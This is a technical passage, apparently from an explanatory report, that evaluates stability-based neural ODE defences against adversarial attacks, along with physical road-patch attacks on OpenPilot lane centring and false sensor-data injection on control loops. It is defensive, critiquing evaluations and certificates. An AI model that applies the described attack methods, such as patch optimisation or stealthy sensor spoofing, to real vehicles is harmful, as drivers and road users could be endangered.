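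Convergence itself can mask the gradient. In the one-feature example, raising the feature slightly from 0.6 raises z(T) by 0.45 times as much at T = 1, but by only about 10⁻⁸ times as much at T = 10, where z(T) rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use. This leaves PGD without a usable gradient, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

Transfer attacks support this explanation. Kang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 without a neural ODE and tested SODEF on the altered images. Its accuracy fell from 55.59 to 34 per cent, and they acknowledge that masked gradients are one possible reason. In a smaller experiment, they found that transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones, which they take as evidence against masking. But that experiment used a version with a linear equation, in which all ten classes share one equilibrium at zero. This version can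 tell the classes apart only because it stops before converging, so the result may not apply to the full method.

The smaller experiment also separates the effect of stability from that of the final layer. A network with a trainable final layer and no neural ODE kept 2.6 per cent accuracy under PGD. The fixed, spread-out final layer raised this to 20.5 per cent, and the stable equation raised it to 29.2 per cent. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the final layer, which does not rely on Lyapunov stability.

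Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 53.69 to 57.76 per cent, even when they included perturbations transferred from the original network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that this transfer test was flawed because most of the transferred images were unaltered. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, and the original network was already robust.

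Croce and colleagues instead kept the strongest perturbation for each image, whether or not it had fooled the original network. On 1,000 images, the original network scored 53.9 per cent and the version with SODEF 52.2 per cent. The difference is only 17 images, so it is safer to conclude that SODEF did not help than that it did harm. Croce and colleagues did not retest the networks with long integration times.

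They also tested a defence based on feedback control, which corrects a network's internal signals layer by layer. With perturbations limited to 2/255, accuracy was 34.5 per cent when they attacked only the underlying network, but fell to 5.6 per cent when the attack also accounted for the corrections.

### LyaNet and the loss as a Lyapunov function

In the LyaNet method of Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, the Lyapunov function V is the classification loss at the network's current state. Training penalises any state at which V falls more slowly than

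dV/dt = −κV.

If the penalty is exactly zero, the loss on every training example shrinks by at least a factor of e^κ by the end of the run at T = 1. A second theorem covers any image for which the stability condition holds, including images outside the training set.

In the trained networks, the state always starts at zero, and the image acts as a constant input to the equation. An attack on the image therefore disturbs the dynamics for the whole run, as a steady wind disturbs a drone. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues accordingly borrow from input-to-state stability. If the image changes by at most ε, the attacked network satisfies

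dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε,

where L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how strongly the image affects the rate of change of V. Suppose the loss without an attack is certain to end at or below δ. The label then survives every permitted change if

δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ log 2,

because a loss below log 2 means that the correct class has a probability above one half. With δ = 0.1, κ = 1 and ε = 8/255, this requires L to be at most about 30.

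This theorem starts from the image and accounts for the finite integration time, which SODEF's theorem does not. But it requires a value for L, and V must fall fast enough at every state an attacked run can visit. Training checks this condition only at sampled states. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report no values of L and no certified radii, so their evidence for robustness comes from testing against attacks.

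The tests used PGD attacks with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Under these attacks, LyaNet raised accuracy over an ordinary neural ODE from 24.3 to 41.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 22.1 to 53.7 per cent on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 7.2 to 8.9 per cent.

Those networks trained on randomly chosen states. A second version trained only on states along the network's own runs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.0 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower because the time steps were too coarse. Another possible reason, based on the theorem, is that an attack can push the state away from the runs on which this version trained.

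### A stable network that masked its gradients

A year before SODEF, Huang, Yu and colleagues built a stable network, found that it resisted PGD, and investigated why (*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, 2020). Their design pairs two state vectors so that neither can keep amplifying the other. In the simplest case, dx/dt = −z and dz/dt = x, so the point (x, z) moves around a circle and the gap between two trajectories stays constant. Their design is meant to avoid amplifying a perturbation, whereas SODEF is designed to shrink it.

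Huang and colleagues present a proof that this design is Lyapunov stable for every integration time if it includes a little damping. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each state. In a nonlinear system, these eigenvalues establish stability near an equilibrium but do not generally limit the gap between two arbitrary trajectories. The experiments also set the damping to zero by default.

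One version, a small residual network with a stable block as its first layer, was trained only on unaltered images. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with that of an adversarially trained network of similar design. All attacks had a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Attack | Stable first layer | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35 | 45.24 |
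| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| SPSA | 11.68 | 65.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 39.77 |

The stable network was more accurate and more robust than the adversarially trained one when tested only with PGD, even after 1,000 steps. SPSA and the Carlini–Wagner attack reversed this result. SPSA doesn't need the network's gradients, because it estimates a direction by comparing the scores of randomly altered copies of the input. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients of a different loss from PGD's, based on the gap between scores.

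Huang and colleagues traced the misleading gradients to the numerical solver. An adaptive solver adjusts the length of its steps based on its estimated error, so a change to the image also changes the steps. In one run, the solver's first step ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. According to Huang and colleagues, these shifts disturb the gradient that PGD follows.

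To test this, they put the stable block into a larger network and changed only the solver. With an adaptive solver, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 71.20 per cent. With either of two fixed-step solvers, it fell to 0, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 92 per cent. The accuracy of a neural ODE without the stable design also fell, from 42.69 per cent to 0, so its apparent robustness depended on the solver too.

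Lost stability could also explain the result of this comparison, because a coarse fixed-step solver can destroy stability. In the circular example, one step of length 1 with the simplest solver moves the state outward by 41 per cent. But SPSA and the Carlini–Wagner attack defeated the stable network even when it used its adaptive solver, so lost stability can't explain their success.

### Matching the regions to the classes

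Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that in earlier methods the regions of attraction can differ from the regions where the classifier assigns each label. Their Zubov-Net uses Zubov's theorem, as the two-stage method for controllers does, but gives each class its own function W. Each W should rise from 0 at the class's equilibrium to 1 at the edge of its region of attraction, and the predicted class is the one with the lowest W. Training penalises wrong labels and violations of Zubov's equation, and pushes the regions of different classes apart.

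If Zubov's equation holds exactly, a correctly labelled image has a certified radius of

(1 − W) / (L₁ L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W. For example, if W is 0.2 at the image's features and the two constants multiply to 10, the radius is 0.08. The whole trajectory stays in the correct region, so the label does not depend on how close the state gets to the equilibrium.

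The trained networks cannot meet this condition exactly. Luo and colleagues compute W as 1 − e^(−V), where V is the output of a network. Since V is always finite, W is below 1 everywhere, so each class's region is the entire feature space. With two or more classes, these regions overlap, but Luo and colleagues prove that they cannot overlap if Zubov's equation holds exactly. The networks must therefore violate the equation, and the formula doesn't certify any radius. Luo and colleagues leave the case of small violations to future work.

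Their PGD results are hard to interpret. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Zubov-Net kept 59.94 per cent accuracy and LyaNet 55.23. But an undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.48 per cent, while the undefended network on RobustBench scores 0.0 under AutoAttack at the same limit. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered Zubov-Net's accuracy by only 0.57 points. A single-step attack also lowered accuracy more than ten steps of PGD did, so PGD was probably not finding the worst perturbations.

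The stronger attacks, all at 16/255, are more informative. Square Attack reduced Zubov-Net's accuracy to 24.91 per cent and LyaNet's to 16.15, while AutoAttack reduced them to 6.84 and 4.32. The best of three adversarially trained networks kept 25.13 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding adversarial training to Zubov-Net gave 25.81. On this evidence, shaping the regions of attraction adds little to adversarial training and cannot replace it.

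Another experiment suggests that faster convergence does not necessarily help. When Luo and colleagues changed the training to let W fall faster than Zubov's equation requires, W fell twice as fast on average, but mean accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack dropped from 65.72 to 64.33 per cent. Replacing the adaptive solver with the simplest fixed-step solver had a modest effect here, lowering the full method's mean accuracy from 67.05 to 65.30 per cent.

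The three defences leave different parts of the argument unproved:

| Requirement | SODEF | LyaNet | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacked image still leads to the right class | Measured with attacks | Proved if L is known and small enough | Proved only if Zubov's equation holds exactly |
| The stability condition holds beyond the training images | Not proved | Assumed for each image | Assumed for the whole region |
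| The state converges far enough by time T | Measured by varying T | Proved under the same assumptions | Not needed if the trajectory stays in the region |

### Unfamiliar inputs and newer tests

Hossein Mirzaei and Mackenzie Mathis applied the idea in AROS (2025) to detecting images unlike those in the training data. An attacker may try to make an unfamiliar image look familiar, or the reverse. AROS trains a neural ODE so that familiar and unfamiliar features settle at separate stable equilibria. It creates artificial unfamiliar features in regions where training features are rare, so it needs no extra images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Mirzaei and Mathis report that detection performance under attack rose from 37.8 to 80.1 per cent. As in SODEF, the equilibria are those of features, so stability alone does not show how far altering an image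 can move its features.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) directly addresses the limited integration time. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a tiny gap between two starting states grows or shrinks up to time T. In the one-feature example with T = 1, the exponent is 1 at the boundary between the classes and about −0.8 at 0.6. Training that suppresses large exponents makes the network less sensitive and creates a band of low confidence between the classes, where attacks may be easier to detect. But the exponent describes only very small perturbations, so a value of −0.8 at 0.6 does not show that an attacker who can move the feature by 0.7 will cross the boundary.

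Work on other defences shows that approximating the gradient can make an attack much weaker. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) tests defences that clean an image with a long iterative process before classifying it. Attackers often approximate the gradient of such a process to save memory. With the full gradient, PGD reduced the accuracy of one diffusion-based defence to 35.48 per cent, whereas an earlier evaluation method had given 67.65 per cent. These defences do not use Lyapunov stability, but a neural ODE also runs through many solver steps, so attacks used to evaluate it should also use the full gradient.

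### A checklist for judging such a defence

1. **Starting point of the proof.** Check whether the theorem begins with a change to the image or with a change to the features. If it begins with the features, look for a bound on how far a permitted change to the image can move them.
2. **Coverage.** Check whether the stability condition holds at every state an attack can reach, or only at training points or on average.
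3. **Time and solver.** Find out how far the state has converged when the solver stops. Repeat the attacks with a finer fixed-step solver and with several integration times.
4. **Signs of masked gradients.** Be suspicious if a white-box attack does less damage than a black-box one, if one step does more damage than many, or if accuracy hardly falls as the limit grows.
5. **Comparison without the stable part.** Attack the same network without its neural ODE, and transfer the perturbations to the full defence, including those that failed on the simpler network. Keep the final layer the same in both, so that the comparison isolates the effect of stability.

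## Where the guarantees break in deployed systems

A certificate applies to a model of the system, and the real machine can differ from that model anywhere between the sensor and the motor. The sensor may give a false reading, the camera may record weather that was missing from the training images, or the computer may hold an action for too long. Tests based on the same assumptions as the proof rarely reveal such failures.

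### A loop that settles in the wrong place

Suppose the sensor of the one-number plant always reads 0.5 too high. With k = 1.2 and no motor limit, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 1.2 (x(t) + 0.5) = −0.6.

The state moves to −0.6 in one step and stays there. If something pushes it away, it returns to −0.6, so the loop is asymptotically stable around the wrong point. The stability proof gave the right convergence rate, but it assumed an error-free sensor.

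When the state is −0.6, the sensor reads −0.1. An engineer who judged the test by the loop's own log would see a steady value near zero and underestimate the deviation sixfold. Integral action, a common remedy for steady errors, would adjust the control action until the reading was exactly zero, but the state would then be −0.5.

A test can reveal the sensor fault only if a second instrument is used. A proof still needs a bound on the sensor error, which the disturbance gain of 1.2 converts into a bound on the state.

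### Patches on the road

Lane centring, a common driver-assistance feature, can fail in the same way. A neural network finds the lane lines in a camera image, and a controller steers the car towards the middle of the detected lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars. They designed a road patch, 5.4 metres wide and usually 24 to 36 metres long, with a pattern that looks like dirt. The real lane lines stay visible on the patch, but the network detects a lane that bends to one side.

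Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the car drift across the lane boundary within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react. A typical car crosses the boundary after drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, at least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

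Fooling the network on a single frame barely moves the car because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 miles per hour, one bad frame shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. Fooling it for 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames at 20 frames a second, makes the car drift over a hundred times further than the roughly 5 millimetres that 18 separate shifts would add up to. The drift is larger because the plant accumulates the errors. The steering angle changes the car's heading, and the heading changes its position. While the steering keeps turning at its limit, the sideways drift grows approximately with the cube of time.

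The attacker also has to allow for feedback, because once the car starts to drift, its camera captures the patch from a new angle. Sato and colleagues simulated this motion while optimising the patch. With 12-metre patches, their attack succeeded in 66 per cent of scenarios. A version that optimised the patch for shifted and rotated views of a single frame never succeeded at that length.

Sato and colleagues tested the attack in separate parts and did not drive a real car over a full-size patch. A printed patch at one-twelfth scale, filmed with OpenPilot's own camera, produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees expected from the design. In a simulator, a car driven by the full system hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. On a real Toyota Camry, they fed a recorded attack into the software at the network's output, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside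 the lane in all ten trials. Without the attack, it hit none.

A stability proof for the steering controller would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the crashes. In the simulator, the cars first corrected their starting offset and moved to the middle of the lane, as a stable control loop should, and then followed the bent lane into the obstacle.

A pixel certificate at the usual limit of 8/255 would not have applied either, because the patches changed some pixels by about 51/255. A certificate for larger changes would still bound the detected lane in only one frame at a time. To cover the attack, an engineer would need the disturbance gain of the steering loop and a bound on the lane error that holds for every frame with a patch in view. If that gain were 1.2, as in the one-number loop, the lane estimate could be off by at most 0.61 metres before the car might leave a highway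 lane.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reduces the drift by having the planner account for the network's uncertainty. In simulation, the patches moved the original OpenPilot by 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the modified version by 0.1 to 0.4 metres. A drift of 0.4 metres would still exceed the margin that Sato and colleagues calculated for a local road. The measurements also do not bound the drift that a patch designed against the new planner could cause.

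### Later attacks and the safeguards around the loop

Patches are one of several options for an attacker. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists stickers, traffic cones, projected lane lines and shadows, and notes that shadow attacks depend heavily on the weather and time of day.

Newer attacks give the adversary finer control. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches shown on a phone screen steered a physical test vehicle. One patch turned the steering left by 20.5 degrees on average and 50 degrees at its peak. Another turned it right by 13.1 degrees, and a third brought it back close to straight. An attacker who can switch patches can choose a sequence of errors, so a test with a constant sensor offset would not cover this attack.

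The choice of test metric matters too. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against driving planners that generate a whole trajectory from camera images. On one driving log, the collision rate of a planner called DiffusionDrive doubled from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, but the vehicle never left the road, so an evaluation that counted only road departures would have missed the problem. Over all logs, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent.

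An attack that fools the network may also leave the car's behaviour unchanged. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking, planning and control can compensate for missed detections. Because the network's error rate under attack can overstate or understate the danger, closed-loop tests are necessary.

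Safeguards help only if the attack does not also affect them. In the Camry trials, the lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Sato and colleagues never observed automatic emergency braking.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied these safeguards in a closed-loop simulation of a later OpenPilot version. They changed the network's outputs by amounts that earlier patch attacks had produced, then compared no emergency braking, emergency braking that used the attacked data, and emergency braking that used an independent sensor. Their braking system acts on the time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. At 50 miles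 per hour behind a car doing 30, it starts braking about 53 metres away. If a patch makes the car ahead look 15 metres farther away and the brakes use the same data, braking starts when the true distance is about 38 metres.

OpenPilot also blocks accelerations above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². This check limits how hard a false command can make the car accelerate or brake, but a false command within those limits still passes. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on steering were the hardest to counter, that highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents, and that independent sensors were critical for emergency braking. Some safeguards also interfered with each other, so they need to be tested together as well as separately.

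### From pixels to position

An input-to-state proof needs a limit on the measurement error in the units of the state, such as metres, whereas an image certificate limits the change in pixel values. The perception network converts pixel values into a state estimate, and small pixel changes often allow a large error in that estimate. Suppose an image consists of 42,336 numbers, as in the pendulum experiment with camera images. If every number may change by 8/255, the total change can have a Euclidean length of about 6.5. A network whose position estimate has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1 metres per unit could then be wrong by 0.65 metres, which is almost enough to take a car out of a highway lane.

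Lowering the Lipschitz constant eventually conflicts with accuracy. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no image change of length r or less moves the position estimate by more than 0.1 metres. If driving 0.2 metres sideways changes the image by less than r, the estimates before and after the move differ by at most 0.1 metres, so at least one of them is off by 0.05 metres or more. How large r can be without forcing such an error depends on the scene. On a road with faint markings in fog, a sideways movement hardly changes the image, so an accurate network has to react strongly to small differences.

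Most physical changes do not fit inside a pixel ball. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that an attacker in the physical world cannot edit pixels one by one. The attacker has to use an object, whose appearance depends on its material, the lighting and the camera's position. Rain can alter every pixel without an attacker.

One direct remedy is to measure the position error against an independent reference, across the weather, lighting and roads in which the machine will operate. This gives a statistical bound for those conditions, which does not cover an adversarial patch that was absent from the measurements. But the bound is in metres, so an engineer can use it directly in the stability calculation.

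### When accuracy costs robustness

Better training does not always make a perception-based loop safer. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in a common kind of state estimator, a linear filter. The filter predicts the next state from the plant model, then corrects the prediction towards the new measurement by an amount set by a gain K. With K = 0 the filter uses only its prediction, and in the simplest case K = 1 means that it uses only the measurement.

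Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t) and its sensor reads x(t) + v(t), where w and v are random with variance 1. The Kalman filter's gain, about 0.60, is the most accurate. The table compares it with two smaller gains, first with the expected sensor noise and then with noise of variance 5, which rain might cause.

| Gain K | Mean squared error, noise variance 1 | Mean squared error, noise variance 5 |
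|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The Kalman filter is best under the expected noise, but the filter with a gain of 0.30 does better once the noise variance exceeds about 2.4. Al Makdah and colleagues define sensitivity as how fast the mean squared error grows with the noise variance. They prove that, among the best filters at each level of accuracy, lower sensitivity always means a larger error under the expected noise. In their simulation of a vehicle with a camera, the controller followed its path better with a Kalman filter under the expected noise, but better with a less sensitive filter when the noise variance was 25 times as high.

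The paper's title is broader than its theorem. The proof covers linear filters whose gain stays fixed when the noise changes. It would not cover a system that detected rain and changed its gain. Al Makdah and colleagues also state that their sensitivity metric measures average performance under changed noise, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, analyse the worst case, with an attacker who adds a perturbation of limited size to the measurements. When an estimator multiplies a single reading by L and the attacker may change the reading by ε, the expected squared error rises by

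2ε |L| × (average absolute error) + ε² L².

A large L therefore lets the attacker shift the estimate further. If a sensor reading changes by only 0.1 per metre of movement, the estimator has to multiply it by about 10, so a false change of 0.05 in the reading shifts the estimate by 0.5 metres. If the reading changes by 1 per metre, the same attack shifts the estimate by 0.05 metres. Control engineers call the state in the first case poorly observable, and Zhang and colleagues show that the conflict is more severe in systems with such states.

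*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to the controller. The plant is linear, and both random noise and an adversary disturb it. One controller minimizes the average cost under random noise alone, and a second also prepares for the adversary. The paper bounds how much higher that average cost is with the second controller. The upper bound is larger when the actions can barely move the state in some direction, and the lower bound is larger when disturbances build up strongly in the loop with the first controller.

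The one-number plant shows how much the trade-off between average cost and worst-case deviation can vary. Suppose the cost at each step is x² + u², random wind of variance 1 acts on the plant, and the sensor is exact. The lowest average cost is 1.95, at a gain of about 0.79. Raising the gain to 0.95 increases the average cost by 4 per cent, but the largest deviation that a steady wind of strength 1 can cause falls from 1.69 to 1.33. If the motor were a tenth as strong, the same push would need ten times the action, and limiting the deviation to 1.33 would raise the lowest possible average cost from about 47 to 97. If the cost did not include u², a gain of 1.2 would minimise both the average cost and the largest deviation.

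Lee and colleagues found in simulations that weak actuators and poor observability make each other's effects worse. These effects don't show up in a benchmark run only in nominal conditions, because it ranks estimators only by their accuracy in those conditions. Repeating the benchmark at several noise levels and with worst-case sensor perturbations shows how much protection an estimator gains for each loss of accuracy.

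### The gap between model and machine

Stability proofs use equations, and engineers often check the equations in a detailed simulator before trying the machine. They can measure how far the two deviate. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) run the equations and the simulator from many starting states with many actions, and fit a function that bounds the difference after one step. The controller then treats this function as a disturbance that depends on the state and the action.

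Such a function is more useful than a single number. Suppose the one-number model is wrong by at most 0.05 + 0.1|x| per step. For x between −5 and 5, the error is at most 0.55. With k = 1.2 and no motor limit, a proof that uses only this maximum shows that the state ends up within 0.55 of zero. A proof that uses the full function shows that the state ends up within about 0.056 of zero, because the error bound shrinks as the state approaches zero.

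A 2025 version of the method assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and action, but realistic simulators include random sensor noise and motor faults. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran that version's controller for a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting point, it hit an obstacle in 44 runs. The new version bounds the gap between the equations and the simulator's average result, and its controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that starting point.

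The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It certifies, with 95.95 per cent confidence, that the expected trajectory reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. The expected trajectory can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average trajectory runs down the middle.

The confidence figure also needs care because the proof limits the chance of a bad estimate for only one combination of state and action at a time. The guarantee has to hold for all sampled combinations together, and the chance that at least one estimate is bad can be much higher. The bound also allows a position error of about 0.11 per step, while the robot in the model moves at most 0.01 per step. A disturbance that large could overpower every action if it always pushed in the same direction, so the bound alone cannot explain why the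 controller avoided the obstacles.

The method compares equations with a simulator, and applying the result to the real machine assumes that the simulator is accurate. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. In ordinary tests, a simulation gap appears as a controller that succeeds in simulation but occasionally fails on hardware. Repeated hardware runs from many starting states, especially near the edge of the certified region, would supply the missing evidence.

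### Held and rounded actions

A digital controller computes an action and holds it until the next update, so if the processor skips an update, the plant keeps receiving the old action. On the one-number plant with k = 1.2, the first step brings the state from 1 to 0. If the action stays at −1.2 for a second step, the state moves to −1.2. When the computer misses every second update, the deviation grows by 20 per cent every two steps, and a loop that otherwise converges as fast as possible becomes unstable.

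When the controller holds each action for m steps, the state at the next update is

(1.2^m − k (1.2^m − 1) / 0.2) times the old one.

The loop is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which leaves less and less room for k:

| Steps between updates | Stable range of k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.47 |

Some systems skip updates to save communication. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, study neural policies that receive a new state only when it differs enough from the last one sent. They derive conditions under which the loop stays stable, and use optimisation to choose the update rule while enlarging the certified region of attraction. The proof therefore covers the update rule used in deployment.

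On the one-number plant with k = 1, suppose the sensor sends an update whenever the state x has moved by more than s|x| from the last value sent. The value the policy uses is then off by at most s|x|, and after each step |x| is at most 0.2 + s times its previous size. The loop is therefore asymptotically stable for every s below 0.8. If the sensor instead ignores movements smaller than a fixed 0.1, the proof only shows that the state ends up within 0.125 of zero.

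Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose the motor accepts only multiples of 0.1 and the controller rounds to the nearest one. With k = 1.2 and a state of 0.04, the controller computes an action of −0.048, which rounds to zero. The state then moves to 0.048, −0.042, 0.049, −0.041 and never settles. The rounding error is at most 0.05, so the state stays within 0.05 of zero once it gets there. With k = 2.15, the loop can amplify the same error by a factor of 20, so the state is only guaranteed to stay within 1 of zero.

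An engineer can avoid a separate rounding analysis by including the available actions in the model. For instance, Sangeerth and colleagues' robot controller chooses among 21 forward speeds spaced 0.1 apart, and the design method uses only those speeds.

Late updates and coarse actions usually appear in tests as a persistent oscillation. A test on a fast desktop computer can miss both, because it may never skip an update and may compute actions more finely than the motor can apply them. The relevant evidence is a log of update times from the deployed computer under full load and a proof that covers the longest interval between updates and the coarsest action in use.

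### Attacks on the control loop

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) surveys attacks on robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It groups attacks on control systems by whether they target sensors, the control loop, actuators or timing. Some of its general claims about why guarantees fail go beyond the evidence.

Changed parameters can destabilise a provably stable controller, because the proof may not hold for a different plant. Whether carefully timed disturbances can do so depends on the loop. Bounded disturbances, however well timed, cannot make the state of a stable linear loop grow without bound, but they may do so if the motor has a limit, as in the wind example, or if the plant is nonlinear.

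The references support this claim less than its wording implies. Ma and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on detecting and identifying attacks. They cite a paper on deceiving anti-lock brake sensors for the related claim that changed payloads or resonance can make drones lose control, and a paper on altered traffic signs for an attack that blurs camera images with sound. Judging by their titles, none of the three papers is an obvious source for the claim it is meant to support, so a safety argument should cite the original experiments instead of the survey.

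The 2021 study Chronos fits the theory better. According to the survey, it showed that a program without special privileges can disturb the timing of perception and control enough to make drones and autonomous vehicles lose control. The skipped updates on the one-number plant show how this can happen even when every measurement is correct.

Ma and colleagues also argue that small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to action, and that safe components do not necessarily make a safe system. Both can happen, but neither is inevitable. How much a measurement error grows depends on the loop's disturbance gain, and the detector attacks with a 70 per cent success rate had no effect on the whole car. Components that satisfy the conditions of the small-gain theorem form a stable loop. The survey also calls policy certification "fundamentally insufficient" because the same action has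 different consequences in different states. This is a fair objection to certifying a network alone, but a Lyapunov proof for the closed loop accounts for the state, within the region and plant model it covers.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli showed in 2010 that false sensor data can destabilise a system under LQG control without triggering its fault detector. The one-number plant shows how such an attack can work. Suppose the state is 0.001 and the attacker subtracts 0.001 from the sensor reading. The policy receives zero and does nothing, so the state grows by 20 per cent. The attacker subtracts the new value at each later step. After 50 steps the state is about 9.1, but the policy has received only zeros. If the real sensor is noisy, the attacker leaves the noise in place so that the readings look normal.

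This attack works because the plant is unstable. On a plant that multiplies its state by 0.8, the hidden deviation would die out. The attack does not contradict an input-to-state proof, because the false part of the reading eventually exceeds any fixed limit. No test that relies only on the attacked sensor can reveal the attack, but a comparison with a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach could. An alarm set to trigger when the two readings differ by more than 0.1 would go off after 26 steps, when the state is still only 0.11 from zero.

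## Writing and judging a safety claim

A safety claim can fail even if every certificate behind it is valid, because the conclusion of one certificate may not satisfy the assumptions of the next. A good way to find such gaps is to write down exactly what each certificate assumes and guarantees, then compare each guarantee with the next certificate's assumptions.

### Three certificates for one car

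Our example is a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. Twenty times a second, a neural network called the lane detector estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, and a steering controller acts on the estimate. The engineers have three pieces of evidence. All numbers for this car are invented, except the distances to the lane boundary.

| Question | Detector certificate | Lyapunov certificate | Disturbance bound |
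|---|---|---|---|
| What object does it cover? | The lane detector, at 900 of 1,000 test images | The steering loop, near the lane centre | The same loop |
| What does the perturbation change? | The colour values | The starting position | The measured position, as well as the starting position |
| Where does it enter? | Between the camera and the network | At the car, at time zero | At the controller's input |
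| How long does it last? | One frame | One instant | Every step, indefinitely |
| What is the conclusion? | The estimate moves by at most 0.05 m | The car converges to the lane centre | The deviation stays below a stated limit |
| What are the assumptions? | No colour value changes by more than 2/255 | The car model is exact, the road is straight, the speed is 20 m/s, and the controller receives the exact state | As for the Lyapunov certificate, except that the position may be wrong by up to 0.4 m |

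The detector certificate supports this sentence: "On 900 of 1,000 test images, no change of up to 2/255 per colour value moves the estimated position by more than 0.05 metres." The sentence is not a claim about the car's true position.

The Lyapunov certificate supports another claim, which does not cover the camera: "In the model, with exact measurements, a car that starts parallel to the lane and within 0.5 metres of its centre converges to the centre."

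The disturbance bound, which is an input-to-state bound, needs a formula. If y(t) is the car's distance from the lane centre after t steps, and the measured position is never wrong by more than e, then

y(t) ≤ 1.2 × 0.95^t × y(0) + 1.5 e, provided that e is at most 0.4 metres.

The supported claim is that, in the model, a car that starts parallel to the lane and within 0.5 metres of its centre satisfies this formula.

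Certifying a system as robust and stable does not show that it keeps the car in its lane under attack. Suppose the detector mistakes a tar seam for a lane line and places the lane centre 0.8 metres too far left. The detector certificate can still hold, but it only guarantees that small attacks will not move this wrong estimate by more than 0.05 metres. The loop converges, as the Lyapunov certificate predicts, but to a point 0.8 metres from the true centre. The disturbance bound does not apply, because the error exceeds 0.4 metres. On a highway, a typical car crosses the lane boundary after drifting 0.735 metres, so this car leaves its lane without contradicting any of the three certificates.

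### The missing bound in metres

The disturbance bound needs a limit on the position error, and neither of the other certificates provides one. The missing statement is that

|estimated position − true position| ≤ E

for every image the camera may record in the stated operating conditions, and for every permitted change to that image.

This error has two parts. Suppose the engineers could prove that, for every unaltered image in those conditions, the estimate is within 0.15 metres of the truth and permitted changes move it by at most 0.05 metres. The error E would then be at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 metres. The second bound would extend the detector certificate from 900 test images to all images in the operating conditions.

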